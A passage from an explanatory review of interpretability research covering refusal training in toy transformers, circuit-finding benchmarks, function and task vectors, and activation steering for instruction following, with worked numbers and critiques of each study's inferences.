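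The researchers again used pairs of sequences with swapped example labels to find out which components produced the refusals. For a network trained to refuse copy-first, they patched activations from a copy-first run, where the network refuses, into the matching copy-last run, where it should answer. In balanced networks, patching the second layer's keys induced refusal, but patching its MLP did not. In imbalanced networks, the keys, the values and the MLP all contributed. The components that could trigger refusal were thus largely the ones that had carried the copying rules before fine-tuning.

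Bruijns and colleagues conclude that refusal training reuses existing circuitry, which would explain why it spreads to the wrong rule in networks with one shared pathway. But the patch does not show that the keys encode refusal. They may still encode only that the examples follow copy-first, while a later part of the network has learned to produce a refusal when it receives that information. Patching in keys recorded before the refusal training would help distinguish these two explanations. If the old keys also induced refusal, the keys would only be identifying the rule.

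Across all the training settings tested, networks whose components specialised more in one rule refused the wrong rule less. This link between separate circuits and precise refusal was much weaker in four-layer networks (correlation −0.21) than in two-layer ones (−0.70).

### Invented profiles with conditional rules

The "Bob works as a" example comes from the second task. Its sentences are short profiles that mention five of nine features, such as name, job, pet and city, each with four possible values. Five conditional rules, including the one about Bob, restrict the combinations. When rules clash, the one with higher priority applies. For example, one rule makes anyone with a pet crane a doctor, and it overrides the rule about builders. A sentence that triggers no rule, or never mentions the feature a rule is about, counts as compliant.

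Bruijns and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on a mixture of compliant and rule-breaking profiles for 800 epochs, or passes through the data, then fine-tuned them on compliant profiles alone for 200 more. In the first phase, 40% of the profiles broke a rule with balanced training, while with imbalanced training the proportion rose from 5% to 80%, with the same average. After fine-tuning, they had each network generate 500 profiles from scratch. Almost none of these broke a rule with either kind of training.

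They then used 250 targeted prompts. Each triggered exactly one rule and stopped where the network had to supply the feature that rule governed, as in "This person is named Bob and works as a". This time the networks differed, and those with balanced training gave considerably more probability to rule-breaking answers.

Free writing hid this partly because it seldom tests a given rule. A random profile tests a particular rule only if it mentions both features and the first has the right value, which has a probability of 5/9 × 4/8 × 1/4, or about 7%. This can't be the whole explanation, since half of the fine-tuning profiles triggered a rule and the networks' own writing would have resembled them. Familiarity probably matters too. A network that writes a whole profile also generates its beginning, so it can produce combinations that appeared in the training data, whereas Bruijns and colleagues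 had excluded the targeted prompts from that data.

Early training seems to have a lasting effect. In a control experiment, the researchers reversed the imbalanced order, so that rule-breaking profiles were common at first and rare later. These networks complied with the targeted prompts better than the ones trained in the original order just before fine-tuning, but worse afterward, when they did about as badly as networks that had seen 80% rule-breaking profiles throughout.

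### From the condition word to the first layer

To find out how the networks connected Bob to building, Bruijns and colleagues first measured how strongly the final token, where the network has to name a job, attended to the condition word "Bob" in each layer. This attention was highest in the early layers, and in the first layer it was significantly higher after imbalanced training. The comparison is between networks trained in different orders, so it doesn't show whether attention to "Bob" differs between a single network's successes and failures.

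They then set the final token's attention to the condition word to zero, in one layer at a time, and scaled up the other weights so that they again added to 1. If the weights were 0.5 on "Bob" and 0.3 and 0.2 on two other tokens, they would become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Doing this in the early layers made the networks break the rules more often. The effect was larger in the first layer after imbalanced training than after balanced training, and it shrank in later layers. The completions remained grammatical, so the intervention had not simply damaged the network. However, information about the name can still reach the final token indirectly, through another token in a later layer. The result therefore shows how much the network depends on the direct link and may understate how much it depends on the name.

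Finally, Bruijns and colleagues tested for sufficiency by recording an attention block's output at the final token of the Bob sentence and using it to overwrite the same output in an otherwise identical sentence with a different name. Patching the early layers made "builder" substantially more likely, and patching later layers had smaller effects. As before, the first layer had the larger effect in networks with imbalanced training, and the completions stayed grammatical. Because denoising is biased towards late components, the stronger effect in early layers is more convincing than a stronger effect in late layers would have been.

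### What the patched vector could carry

Bruijns and colleagues concede that their patch does not isolate the condition. An attention block's output at the final token combines information from every earlier position, so in principle it could encode the pet and the city as well as the name.

In the first layer, the two sentences' outputs can differ only because of the name. No earlier layer has moved information between positions, so every other token has the same value vector in both sentences, and the final token has the same query. The only changes are in what the heads copy from the name's position and how much attention the name takes away from the other tokens. This argument does not extend to later layers, where the name may already have affected the vectors at other positions.

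It remains unclear what form the information about the name takes. The vector might carry the condition "this person is Bob", which later layers use to look up the job. Or the first layer's heads might have learned to convert "Bob" directly into a signal for "builder", in which case the vector already contains the answer. Either would raise the probability of "builder", so the experiment as reported cannot distinguish between them.

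A different source sentence could help show whether the vector carries the name or the answer. A researcher could record the first-layer output for "This person is named Bob and lives in", where the next word should be a city, and patch it into "This person is named Alice and works as a". If "builder" still becomes more likely, the vector carried the name and the rest of the network applied the rule, because "builder" was never the answer in the source sentence. A negative result would be less informative, since the heads may attend to the name only when the next word should be a job. Direct logit attribution could then help by measuring how much the difference between the two vectors raises the logit for "builder" without later layers.

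The rule priorities allow a stricter test. If the network treats the Bob vector as a condition, patching it into a profile with a pet crane should still produce "doctor", because the crane rule takes precedence. If the network answers "builder", the patch has bypassed the system of rules. Bruijns and colleagues patched only prompts that triggered a single rule, so their results don't show which of these happens. A simpler control is to patch in the vector for another name that has no rule attached. Any rise in "builder" answers would then be a side effect of patching.

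### Networks with a known mechanism

A researcher who invents the rules knows what a network should do, but not how the trained network does it. To measure how often these methods find the true mechanism, researchers need networks whose mechanism is known in advance.

One way to get a network with a known mechanism is to write the mechanism as a program. Tracr compiles programs written in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. The compiled network follows the program exactly, but most of its weights and activations are zero, which makes it very unlike a network that has learned from data. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to copy the compiled ones. They first assigned each step of the program to a particular attention head or MLP. During training they repeatedly patched a step in the compiled network and the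 corresponding component in the new one, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also patched the components with no assigned step and penalised any effect on the answer. Without this second penalty, the unassigned components ended up carrying out part of the computation.

The benchmark now has 86 such networks. Gupta and colleagues compared five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of them. ACDC, which patches connections and discards those with little effect, clearly beat most of the alternatives, and only a method based on averaged gradients matched it.

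A method can score well overall and still make many mistakes. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested the same methods and some new ones on a different selection of 16 networks of this kind. One of their own methods reached a median AUROC of 0.946 at separating the true circuit's connections from the rest. But in the median network, only 5.7% of connections belong to the true circuit. At that rate, a network with 262 connections would have about 15 true ones and 247 false ones. With that AUROC, a true connection would on average rank below about 13 false ones.

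Tan and colleagues therefore also limited each method to the number of connections in the true circuit. ACDC did best, with a median precision of 0.708 (the share of kept connections that are correct) and a median recall of 0.562 (the share of the true circuit that it found). For a true circuit of 18 connections, this is roughly equivalent to keeping 14, of which 10 are correct, and missing the other eight. Edge-wise subnetwork probing learns which connections to keep in order to preserve the network's output. It was second only to ACDC at preserving behaviour across a range of circuit sizes, but its median precision under the size limit was 0.5. Reproducing the behaviour is evidently much easier than finding the connections that normally produce it.

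These tests are partly circular, because Gupta and colleagues used patching to enforce the circuits that the methods then have to find. When they checked the networks with other ablations, replacing activations with their average gave the expected results, but setting them to zero changed the output even for some components outside the supposed circuit. They take this partly as support for the common view that zero ablation is unreliable, but accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

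### From small networks to large ones

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task is unlikely to find it in a large language model. This is reasonable, but even failure on the benchmark may not always predict failure on a large model. Two of the gradient-based methods did poorly, and the researchers suspect that the cause was the training procedure, which left the networks with unusually small gradients.

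Success in small networks is even weaker evidence about larger ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a standard score can identify which of two equally large circuits better reproduces the model's answers on new prompts. The score compares the model's output before and after the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. With replacements taken from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.7% of pairs from ten networks with known mechanisms and 18.0% of pairs from pretrained language models. With zeros as replacements, these error rates rose to 28.9% and 41.2%. The two groups also differ in their tasks, so the gap is not purely an effect of pretraining, but error rates from small networks appear to underestimate those in larger ones.

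For pretrained models there is no true circuit to check against. Geng and colleagues could measure only how well a circuit reproduced the model's answers, and Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with *MIB*, a benchmark that includes pretrained models, so they also trained a small network with a known circuit so they could check the connections directly. They warn that GPT-2 Small, the subject of many interpretability studies, may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models.

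The results on training order face the same problem, since Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far the effects occur in larger models, which learn many tasks at once. The first-layer finding in particular may depend on how simple their conditions are. "Bob" is a single token, so the first attention layer can read the whole condition from one position. A condition such as "the user is asking for something dangerous" depends on many words and can take many forms, so a language model would have to combine information over several layers before any component could represent it.

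## Rules shown by examples: function vectors

A language model can pick up a rule from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it will usually continue with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites and the model's weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. The copying networks that Bruijns and colleagues trained did something similar with labelled strings, but the researchers had chosen both rules. A pretrained model has learned to infer many rules from ordinary text, and nobody knows in advance which components carry the rule a prompt illustrates.

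Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small set of attention heads carries much of the information about the rule that a prompt's examples show. They summed the average outputs of these heads into a single vector, called a function vector, and added it to the model's activations on prompts with no examples. The model often followed the rule.

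### Building the vector

The procedure starts with prompts that illustrate one task. For antonyms, each prompt has ten pairs in the form "Q: hot A: cold" and ends with a new question, such as "Q: clean A:". Todd and colleagues kept only the prompts for which the model ranked the right answer first, so the activations came from runs in which it followed the rule. They recorded each head's output at the last token, where the model is about to answer, and averaged it over 100 prompts:

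*ā(h, t) = average output of head h at the last token, over the successful prompts for task t*

Each prompt asks about a different word, so averaging removes most of what is specific to "clean" and "dirty". It leaves what the prompts have in common, which includes their layout as well as the task.

To find out which heads matter, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples. "Hot" might now go with "small" and "big" with "dry", so the examples no longer show a rule. They ran the model on these prompts, replaced one head's output with its average for the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

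*indirect effect of h = P(right answer, with h set to ā(h, t)) − P(right answer, with h left alone)*

This is denoising with an averaged activation. To use invented numbers, if the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.20 after shuffled examples and 0.26 once the head's output is replaced with its average output, the indirect effect is 0.06. The head's average indirect effect is the mean over all the shuffled prompts and tasks. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. The highest average indirect effect was about 0.053, so even the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points on average.

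They then ranked the heads and took the top 10 of GPT-J's 448. (For Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, they took 100 of 5,120.) The ranking pools all the tasks, so the same heads serve for antonyms, capitals and plurals, and only their average outputs differ. The function vector is the sum of these averages:

*v(t) = sum of ā(h, t) over the selected heads*

Finally, they added *v*(antonym) to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, at the last token of a question such as "Q: clean A:". The prompt has no examples, so if the model answers "dirty", the vector must have contributed to that answer.

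Some of the selected heads are in later layers than the one where the vector is added, so the vector introduces their outputs earlier than the network would. Todd and colleagues therefore also tried adding each head's average output in its own layer. Peak accuracy was about the same on most tasks, which suggests that adding the whole sum at one layer is harmless.

### How much of the behaviour returns

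The main results are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalising words, naming capital cities, translating into French, forming the past tense and forming plurals.

| Model and intervention | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unmodified | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average of the whole residual stream added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, unmodified | 52.3% | 8.2% |
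| Llama 2 70B, function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The column without examples is the harder test, because shuffled examples still show what kind of word to answer with, and for some tasks that is enough to guess the rule. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. With the function vector and no examples, GPT-J scored 83.2% on capitals and 48.2% on antonyms, but only 19.7% on the past tense. On 34 further tasks, the average was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

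Todd and colleagues calculated these percentages only from questions that the model answers correctly after ten intact examples, so the target score is 100% by construction. For the results without examples, the recovery formula gives (57.5 − 5.5) / (100 − 5.5), or about 0.55, for GPT-J and about 0.82 for Llama 2 70B.

Selecting questions in this way made little difference, although it could have inflated the method's accuracy because the remaining questions are easier. When Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on all the questions, accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and hardly changed on the rest.

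That check kept the other selection, which determines which prompts go into the averages. If prompts that the model gets wrong produced an equally good vector, the vector would represent the task that the examples illustrate, and the model's occasional failures to carry out that task would need another explanation. The ranking is based on a comparison between informative and shuffled examples, not between success and failure on the same kind of prompt.

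### In ordinary sentences

A function vector also works in ordinary sentences that look nothing like a list of questions and answers. Todd and colleagues put words into such sentences and added GPT-J's antonym vector to the last token and to each token the model then generated. They counted an answer as correct if the antonym appeared within five tokens. The share of correct answers rose from 0.3% to 67.7% with the sentence "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", and from 2.7% to 46.0% with a longer sentence about looking a word up in a dictionary.

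One of the sentences asks for a synonym: "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". The vector still raised the share of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%, and GPT-J gave "heal" as a synonym for "injure". This is strong evidence that the vector is sufficient to produce the behaviour. It also shows that the intervention bypasses whatever determines whether the rule applies, since nothing in the sentence calls for an antonym.

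Vectors can also carry more than the intended task. With the English–French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then continued the sentence in French. The correct answer to every prompt used to compute that vector was a French word, so averaging could not separate "translate this word" from "write in French".

### A rule or a stored answer

A function vector cannot simply carry a finished answer, because the same antonym vector has to produce "dirty" for "clean" and "small" for "big".

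There is still a cheap way for a single vector to do that. If every capital lay in the same direction from its country in the space of word vectors, one fixed offset would turn "France" into "Paris" and "Syria" into "Damascus". The addition itself would do all the work, and the network would need no further computation. Todd and colleagues rule this out for antonyms with a short proof. An offset *v* would need to satisfy

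*big + v = small* and *small + v = big*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *big + 2v = big*, so *v* must be zero, and "big" and "small" would be the same word. The same argument applies to any rule that runs in a cycle. GPT-J's vector for "next item" turned "Sunday" into "Monday", "December" into "January" and "z" into "a".

The effect of depth also suggests that later layers have to process the function vector. A plain offset should work at any layer, including the last, but function vectors lost nearly all their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in the final third of the network.

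A function vector also holds more than a list of likely answers. GPT-J's vector for capitals favours "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" when converted directly into token probabilities. But when Todd and colleagues added it to a question about Syria, the log-probability of "Damascus" rose by 4.9 and that of "London" by 2.2. They also built substitute vectors that favour the same top 100 tokens as the originals. For antonyms, the substitute reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the real vector. Matching all 50,000 tokens raised accuracy to 39.6%, though, so for this task the full set of token probabilities holds much of the information.

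The parts of a task are sometimes separable in its vector, so vectors for simpler tasks can be added and subtracted to make one for a combined task. To make a vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list", Todd and colleagues added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". In GPT-J the result scored 60%, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. But in Llama 2 13B the same sum scored 37%, against 73% for the extracted vector, and for antonyms and French the sums mostly did badly.

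### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently made much the same discovery, and the two preprints appeared on the same day. Their task vector is simpler because it does not involve choosing heads. According to *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), the researcher computes a vector at each layer from prompts with many examples, using the position just before the answer. The researcher then overwrites the state at the same position in a prompt with no examples, measures accuracy for every layer, and keeps the layer with the highest accuracy.

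In the model Pythia 12B, the task vector raised accuracy on picking the last item of a list from 9% to 98%, compared with 100% when the prompt contained examples. Accuracy on naming the next letter of the alphabet was 96% with the task vector and 76% with examples. For the previous letter, it was 24% with the task vector and 42% with examples.

The much weaker result for the whole residual stream in the table above is not a fair comparison of task vectors with function vectors, because Todd and colleagues added the average state to the existing one, whereas a task vector replaces it, at a layer chosen for the task. Both methods show that a state at one position can stand in for a set of examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors also form without large-scale pretraining, in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic tasks. It finds that these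 vectors are noisy and proposes a training method to strengthen them.

### Function vector heads and induction heads

Adding a function vector tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but not whether the model needs these heads when the prompt does contain examples. The model might instead rely on induction heads, which many researchers already took to be the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "John Smith" has appeared once, the head raises the score of "Smith" after a second "John".

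Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for induction by showing the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice and measuring how much of the head's attention went to the token that an induction head would copy. They also gave every head a function vector score, using the average indirect effect. The top 2% of heads by each score had no overlap in seven models and 5% to 15% overlap in the other five.

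The two scores are nonetheless correlated. In most models, function vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing a large batch of induction heads also removes some that contribute to function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore kept the top 2% of one kind whenever they removed the other. They replaced the outputs of the removed heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks not used in the scoring. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it severely. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

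Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion partly because they instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more in most of the models. Both kinds of head therefore help a model use its context, but larger models depend on the function vector heads to follow a rule shown by examples.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training. Many began as induction heads and later became function vector heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction, the simpler copying mechanism, helps a network learn the more abstract function vector mechanism.

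### Heads that work against the right answer

Ranking heads by average indirect effect selects those that raise the probability of the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for heads that respond to the examples in either direction and found many that lower that probability.

The tasks use pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, each labelled A or B. One rule gives A when the two numbers add up to more than 7, so after "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B", the right label for "6,3" is A. Wang tested two families of such rules in three Pythia models, which makes six settings. Wang used direct logit attribution and a permutation test to shortlist heads whose contribution depends on the labels in the examples. Wang then compared prompts with the same question but different rules, and measured how far each head's direct path to the output moved the model towards the right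 label. Heads with a clear positive effect are "writers" and those with a clear negative effect are "cancellers". Across the six settings, Wang counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers.

When Wang set the cancellers' outputs to zero on 500 new prompts, accuracy rose in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing the writers lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In Pythia-410M, on the first family of rules, the effects of the two groups almost cancelled out. Removing the eight writers lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong labels by 0.25, and removing the six cancellers raised it by 0.29, but removing all 14 left it unchanged. Testing them only as a group would therefore have missed both effects.

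The gains in accuracy need some caution because the unmodified models barely follow the rules, scoring between 54.6% and 60.8% with two possible labels. One label is also more common by design. If the number pairs are drawn evenly and each rule comes up equally often, always answering B would be right about 61% of the time for one family and 71% for the other. An intervention that only pushed the model towards B could therefore look like better rule-following. This may have happened when Wang replaced the writers' outputs with averages instead of zeros. Accuracy on the second family rose by 4.0 to 8.8 points, which is unexpected if these heads support the right answer.

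The evidence from other tasks does not have this problem. On prompts about capital cities, removing the cancellers that Wang had found with the number rules raised the right city's logit by 0.14 or 0.23, depending on the family. On antonyms, removing one of the same groups lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56. A head that works against the right answer in one task can therefore support it in another, so "canceller" describes a head's role in a particular task, not a fixed type of head.

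Wang's result affects how to interpret the heads left out of a function vector, because a head with a low or negative average indirect effect may still respond to the rule. It does not show that function vectors themselves contain many heads with opposing effects. Wang chose the heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, whose ranking would tend to exclude heads that counteract the others, and has not compared the two selections under matched conditions.

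### The same rule in a different format

The averages used to build a function vector keep whatever the source prompts have in common, including their format. To measure this effect, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, wrote prompts for seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. In four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, largely regardless of the concept.

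Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs do reflect the concept. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more similar when the prompts shared a concept, whatever their format. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. The top five heads for concept vectors and the top five for function vectors did not overlap in any of the four models.

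To compare the effects, they used prompts with three antonym examples, then two examples of translation into French, then a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% to the beginning of the French word and 2% to "sweet". Adding an antonym vector changed this, but in different ways depending on where the vector came from:

| Source of the antonym vector | Largest gains with a function vector | Largest gain with a concept vector |
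|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), as in "sucré" and "doux" | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The bracket is the start of a multiple-choice answer such as "(d)". The function vector evidently encodes something closer to "give the antonym in the way these prompts do" than to the bare concept. This is consistent with the results in ordinary sentences, where the vectors all came from open questions in English and the sentences also called for an English word. Todd and colleagues had also tried 20 other prompt templates, on which GPT-J's average accuracy without examples was 40.0%, but these were all variants of an input followed by its output. A similar question applies to vectors taken from written instructions, which the next section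 covers.

Concept vectors seem to represent the rule better than function vectors do, but they fail the sufficiency test that function vectors pass. Adding a concept vector to a prompt with no examples had almost no effect. It can strengthen a concept that the prompt already contains, and Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the model may need function vectors to start the task at all. They leave open whether the two kinds of vector interact or whether concept vectors belong to a backup route. Either way, the heads that represent the rule most consistently are not the ones that make the model follow it, so a researcher who chose heads for consistency would have picked the wrong candidates for a sufficiency test.

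### How the examples add up

A function vector averaged over 100 prompts says little about how the model gets from ten examples to one rule. A separate group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore worked with the function vector of a single prompt. To isolate the contribution of one example, they blocked the last token's attention to all the others and recorded the vector that the heads then produced. They did this for each example and fitted a weighted sum:

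*v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ*

Here *v₁* is the vector from the first example alone. The weights depend only on an example's position, so they are the same for every prompt in a batch. On average, the sum had a cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector and accounted for at least 87.5% of its variation. When added to prompts with no examples, the sum produced most of the accuracy that the real vector did.

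But the examples do not all count equally. "Put → put" could illustrate the past tense or plain copying, while "go → went" clearly illustrates the past tense. In one experiment on verbs, Wang and colleagues used three clear examples and seven ambiguous ones. In the intact model, the clear examples received 61% of the heads' attention to examples. When the researchers stopped the examples from attending to one another, that share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that equal attention would give.

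That shift could help by changing where the heads attend or what information they take from there. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by taking queries and keys from one version of the model and values from the other, in all four combinations. Most of the improvement, and the most consistent part of it, came from the queries and keys. Changing the values sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Bruijns and colleagues had found a similar division in their balanced copying networks, where restoring the keys alone brought back the rule. These are all simple word-to-word tasks, though, and the sum describes only how the vector forms. The later layers that turn it into an answer may not be linear.

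### What a single vector leaves out

If examples are combined into one vector, some information must be lost. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that a task vector acts like a single example blended from the originals, and they work out what such an example could not express.

Their argument uses a simplified transformer with linear attention. For a question *x*, it adds up the answers in the examples, each weighted by how similar the example's input is to the question:

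*prediction = y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x)*

A task vector replaces all of these with one blended input *X* and one blended answer *Y*, which leaves

*prediction = Y(X·x)*

Whatever the question, the prediction is now a multiple of *Y*. In mathematical terms, the mapping has rank one.

Swapping the case of a letter shows the difference. Let "a" be the vector (1, 0) and "A" the vector (0, 1), and suppose the prompt has two examples, "a → A" and "A → a". If the examples are kept separate, the question "a" has similarity 1 to the first and 0 to the second, so the prediction is (0, 1), which is "A". For the question "A", the prediction is (1, 0), which is "a". Averaging the two examples makes both the input and the answer (½, ½), so the prediction is (¼, ¼) for either question. This gives "a" and "A" equal weight, so the prediction doesn't identify the correct case.

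More generally, Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one mapping can send *x* to *y* and *y* back to *x* only if *y* equals *x* or −*x*. They tested the prediction in Llama-7B with tasks that run in both directions, using ten examples:

| Task | One direction: examples / task vector | Both directions mixed: examples / task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 55% |
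| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 76% / 51% |
| Present to past tense | 98% / 91% | 52% / 33% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 54% / 35% |
| Copying a letter | – | 100% / 98% |
| Antonyms | – | 83% / 73% |

In the first row, the model with the task vector got the letter right but chose the case almost at random. Copying and antonyms are exceptions the theory allows, since copying means *y* = *x* and an antonym might be represented as something like −*x*. Representing antonyms this way also fits the proof by Todd and colleagues that adding a fixed offset cannot produce antonyms, because reversing a vector is a different operation from adding to it. The tense and translation rows are weaker evidence, since the model did much worse on the mixed tasks even when given the examples.

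The experiment supports the limit better than the proof does. The proof requires the model to output *y* exactly, but a language model only has to give *y* the highest score. If the blend has weights of 1 and −1 instead of two halves, the prediction is (−1, 1) for "a" and (1, −1) for "A", and the right letter scores highest both times. Taken literally, the theory would also rule out tasks that task vectors can do, such as naming dozens of different capitals, because a mapping whose output always lies along one line could never produce that many answers. Real models have MLPs and nonlinear attention that make up for much of this, but the theory does not quantify their effect.

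The case-swapping result matters most for conditional rules, because "Change lower case to upper and upper case to lower" is itself one. The single vector reproduced the operation on the letter but not its dependence on the letter's case. A vector that works well for a rule with one branch may therefore fail for a rule with two, even if the unmodified model handles both perfectly.

Dong and colleagues tried to overcome the limit by inserting several vectors, one at the arrow in each example and one at the final arrow. In Llama-13B, this beat a single vector on the two-way tasks by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The method also needs examples in the prompt where the extra vectors can be inserted, so the input is no longer neutral.

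## Rules stated as instructions

People usually tell a language model what to do in words, such as "answer in French" or "use only lower-case letters", without giving examples. An instruction can only affect the answer by changing the model's activations. A researcher can therefore measure that change, delete the instruction from the prompt, and add the change back to the activations to see whether the model still complies.

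### Turning an instruction into a vector

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, did this with four small chat models. They paired plain requests, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with the same requests plus an instruction, such as "ensuring the output is valid JSON". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences over many pairs:

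*v = average of (x⁺ − x)*

Here *x⁺* is the activation with the instruction and *x* is the activation without it. Dividing *v* by its length gives a direction *u* of length 1.

In ordinary steering, the researcher picks one strength and uses it everywhere. For format rules, Stolfo and colleagues calculated a new strength *c* for each token:

*c = z̄ − x′·u*

*steered activation = x′ + c·u*

The dot product *x′·u* measures how far the current activation *x′* extends in the direction of the instruction, and *z̄* is the average of this measure over prompts that contain the instruction. Suppose *z̄* is 12. A token whose activation measures 3 is raised by 9, and one that measures 11 is raised by 1, so every token ends up at the average level that the written instruction produces. They made this change at every token in a single layer, which they chose by testing several layers on separate prompts.

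The test used 163 prompts with format rules from the IFEval benchmark. With the instruction deleted, the models complied about 10% of the time, because some answers satisfy a rule by accident, such as by containing no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt and no steering, compliance was between 60% and 90%, depending on the model. By the recovery formula, steering restored between 0.25 ((30 − 10) / (90 − 10)) and 0.40 ((30 − 10) / (60 − 10)) of the instruction's effect. Steering also noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models when the prompt already contained the instruction.

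### Which instructions work as vectors

The average was 30%, but results varied widely between instructions. In the model Phi-3, steering worked well for writing in lower case and for highlighting parts of the text, but not reliably for ending the answer with a particular sentence.

The request for lower case is the same in every prompt, so the differences between the paired activations have a lot in common, and averaging preserves what they share. The required closing sentence varies between prompts, from "Hope you agree with me" to "Is there anything else I can help with?", so the average may keep the idea of a set ending but loses the words. No fixed vector could produce the right sentence each time, because the sentence changes from prompt to prompt and the neutral input does not contain it. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles the instruction when it is included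 in the input.

Stolfo and colleagues made a single vector for length from general requests to be brief and set its strength by hand, because computing a separate vector for every possible limit would be impractical. When asked for a movie plot, Phi-3 wrote 324 words without the vector, 81 at a strength of 20 and 23 at a strength of 40. The vector represents a general instruction to be brief, without a specific limit. When the prompt did give a limit of one to five sentences, adding the vector made the model keep to it more often.

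Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector from prompts such as "ensure the word *w* does not appear in the answer" and found that adding it made the forbidden word more likely. The two prompts in each pair differed in whether they mentioned the word as well as whether they forbade it, and the mention had the larger effect on the average. The researchers then computed a vector for *including* the word and subtracted it, which made the word appear less often. This controls the output well, but it is probably not what the model does when it reads "do not".

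Other vectors also carry associations beyond the instruction itself. When the vector for answering in Urdu is converted directly into token scores, "Islam" and "Pakistan" score highly. Similarly, the English–French function vector carried a tendency to continue in French.

### Whether the answers are still useful

To check whether steering had made the responses worse, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about what a good response to each plain request would contain. For an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency, one question was whether it describes the political, social and economic climate of the time. GPT-4o then answered the questions for each response, without seeing the format instruction, and the quality score was the share of "yes" answers.

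Steering without the written instruction lowered the score slightly, about as much as writing the instruction into the prompt did. Comparing the two is sensible because a model restricted to JSON or three sentences will cover less. But some steered answers contained repetition or nonsense, and a few complete failures may not show in an average score.

### A written instruction does not push evenly

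A written instruction affects a model more at some tokens than at others, so setting every token to the same level, though convenient, does not match its effect. To measure an instruction's effect, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took an answer that a model had written under an instruction, ran the model over it with and without the instruction in the prompt, and subtracted the activations at each token. When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to flatter the user, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

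This might be useful because an instruction to write in lower case matters at the start of a sentence or before a name, but hardly at all in the middle of an ordinary phrase. A constant push at those other tokens can only do harm.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the token's own activation:

*strength = the larger of 0 and (w·x′ + b)*

They learned the weights *w*, the constant *b* and the steering direction from answers written under the instruction. The resulting method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on two of them. These results fit the idea that uneven pushes are part of how instructions work. But they also trained some versions only to make the prompted answer likely, without matching the activations that the prompt produces. These versions did better for some types of behaviour, so even very effective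 steering need not resemble the effect of the written instruction.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

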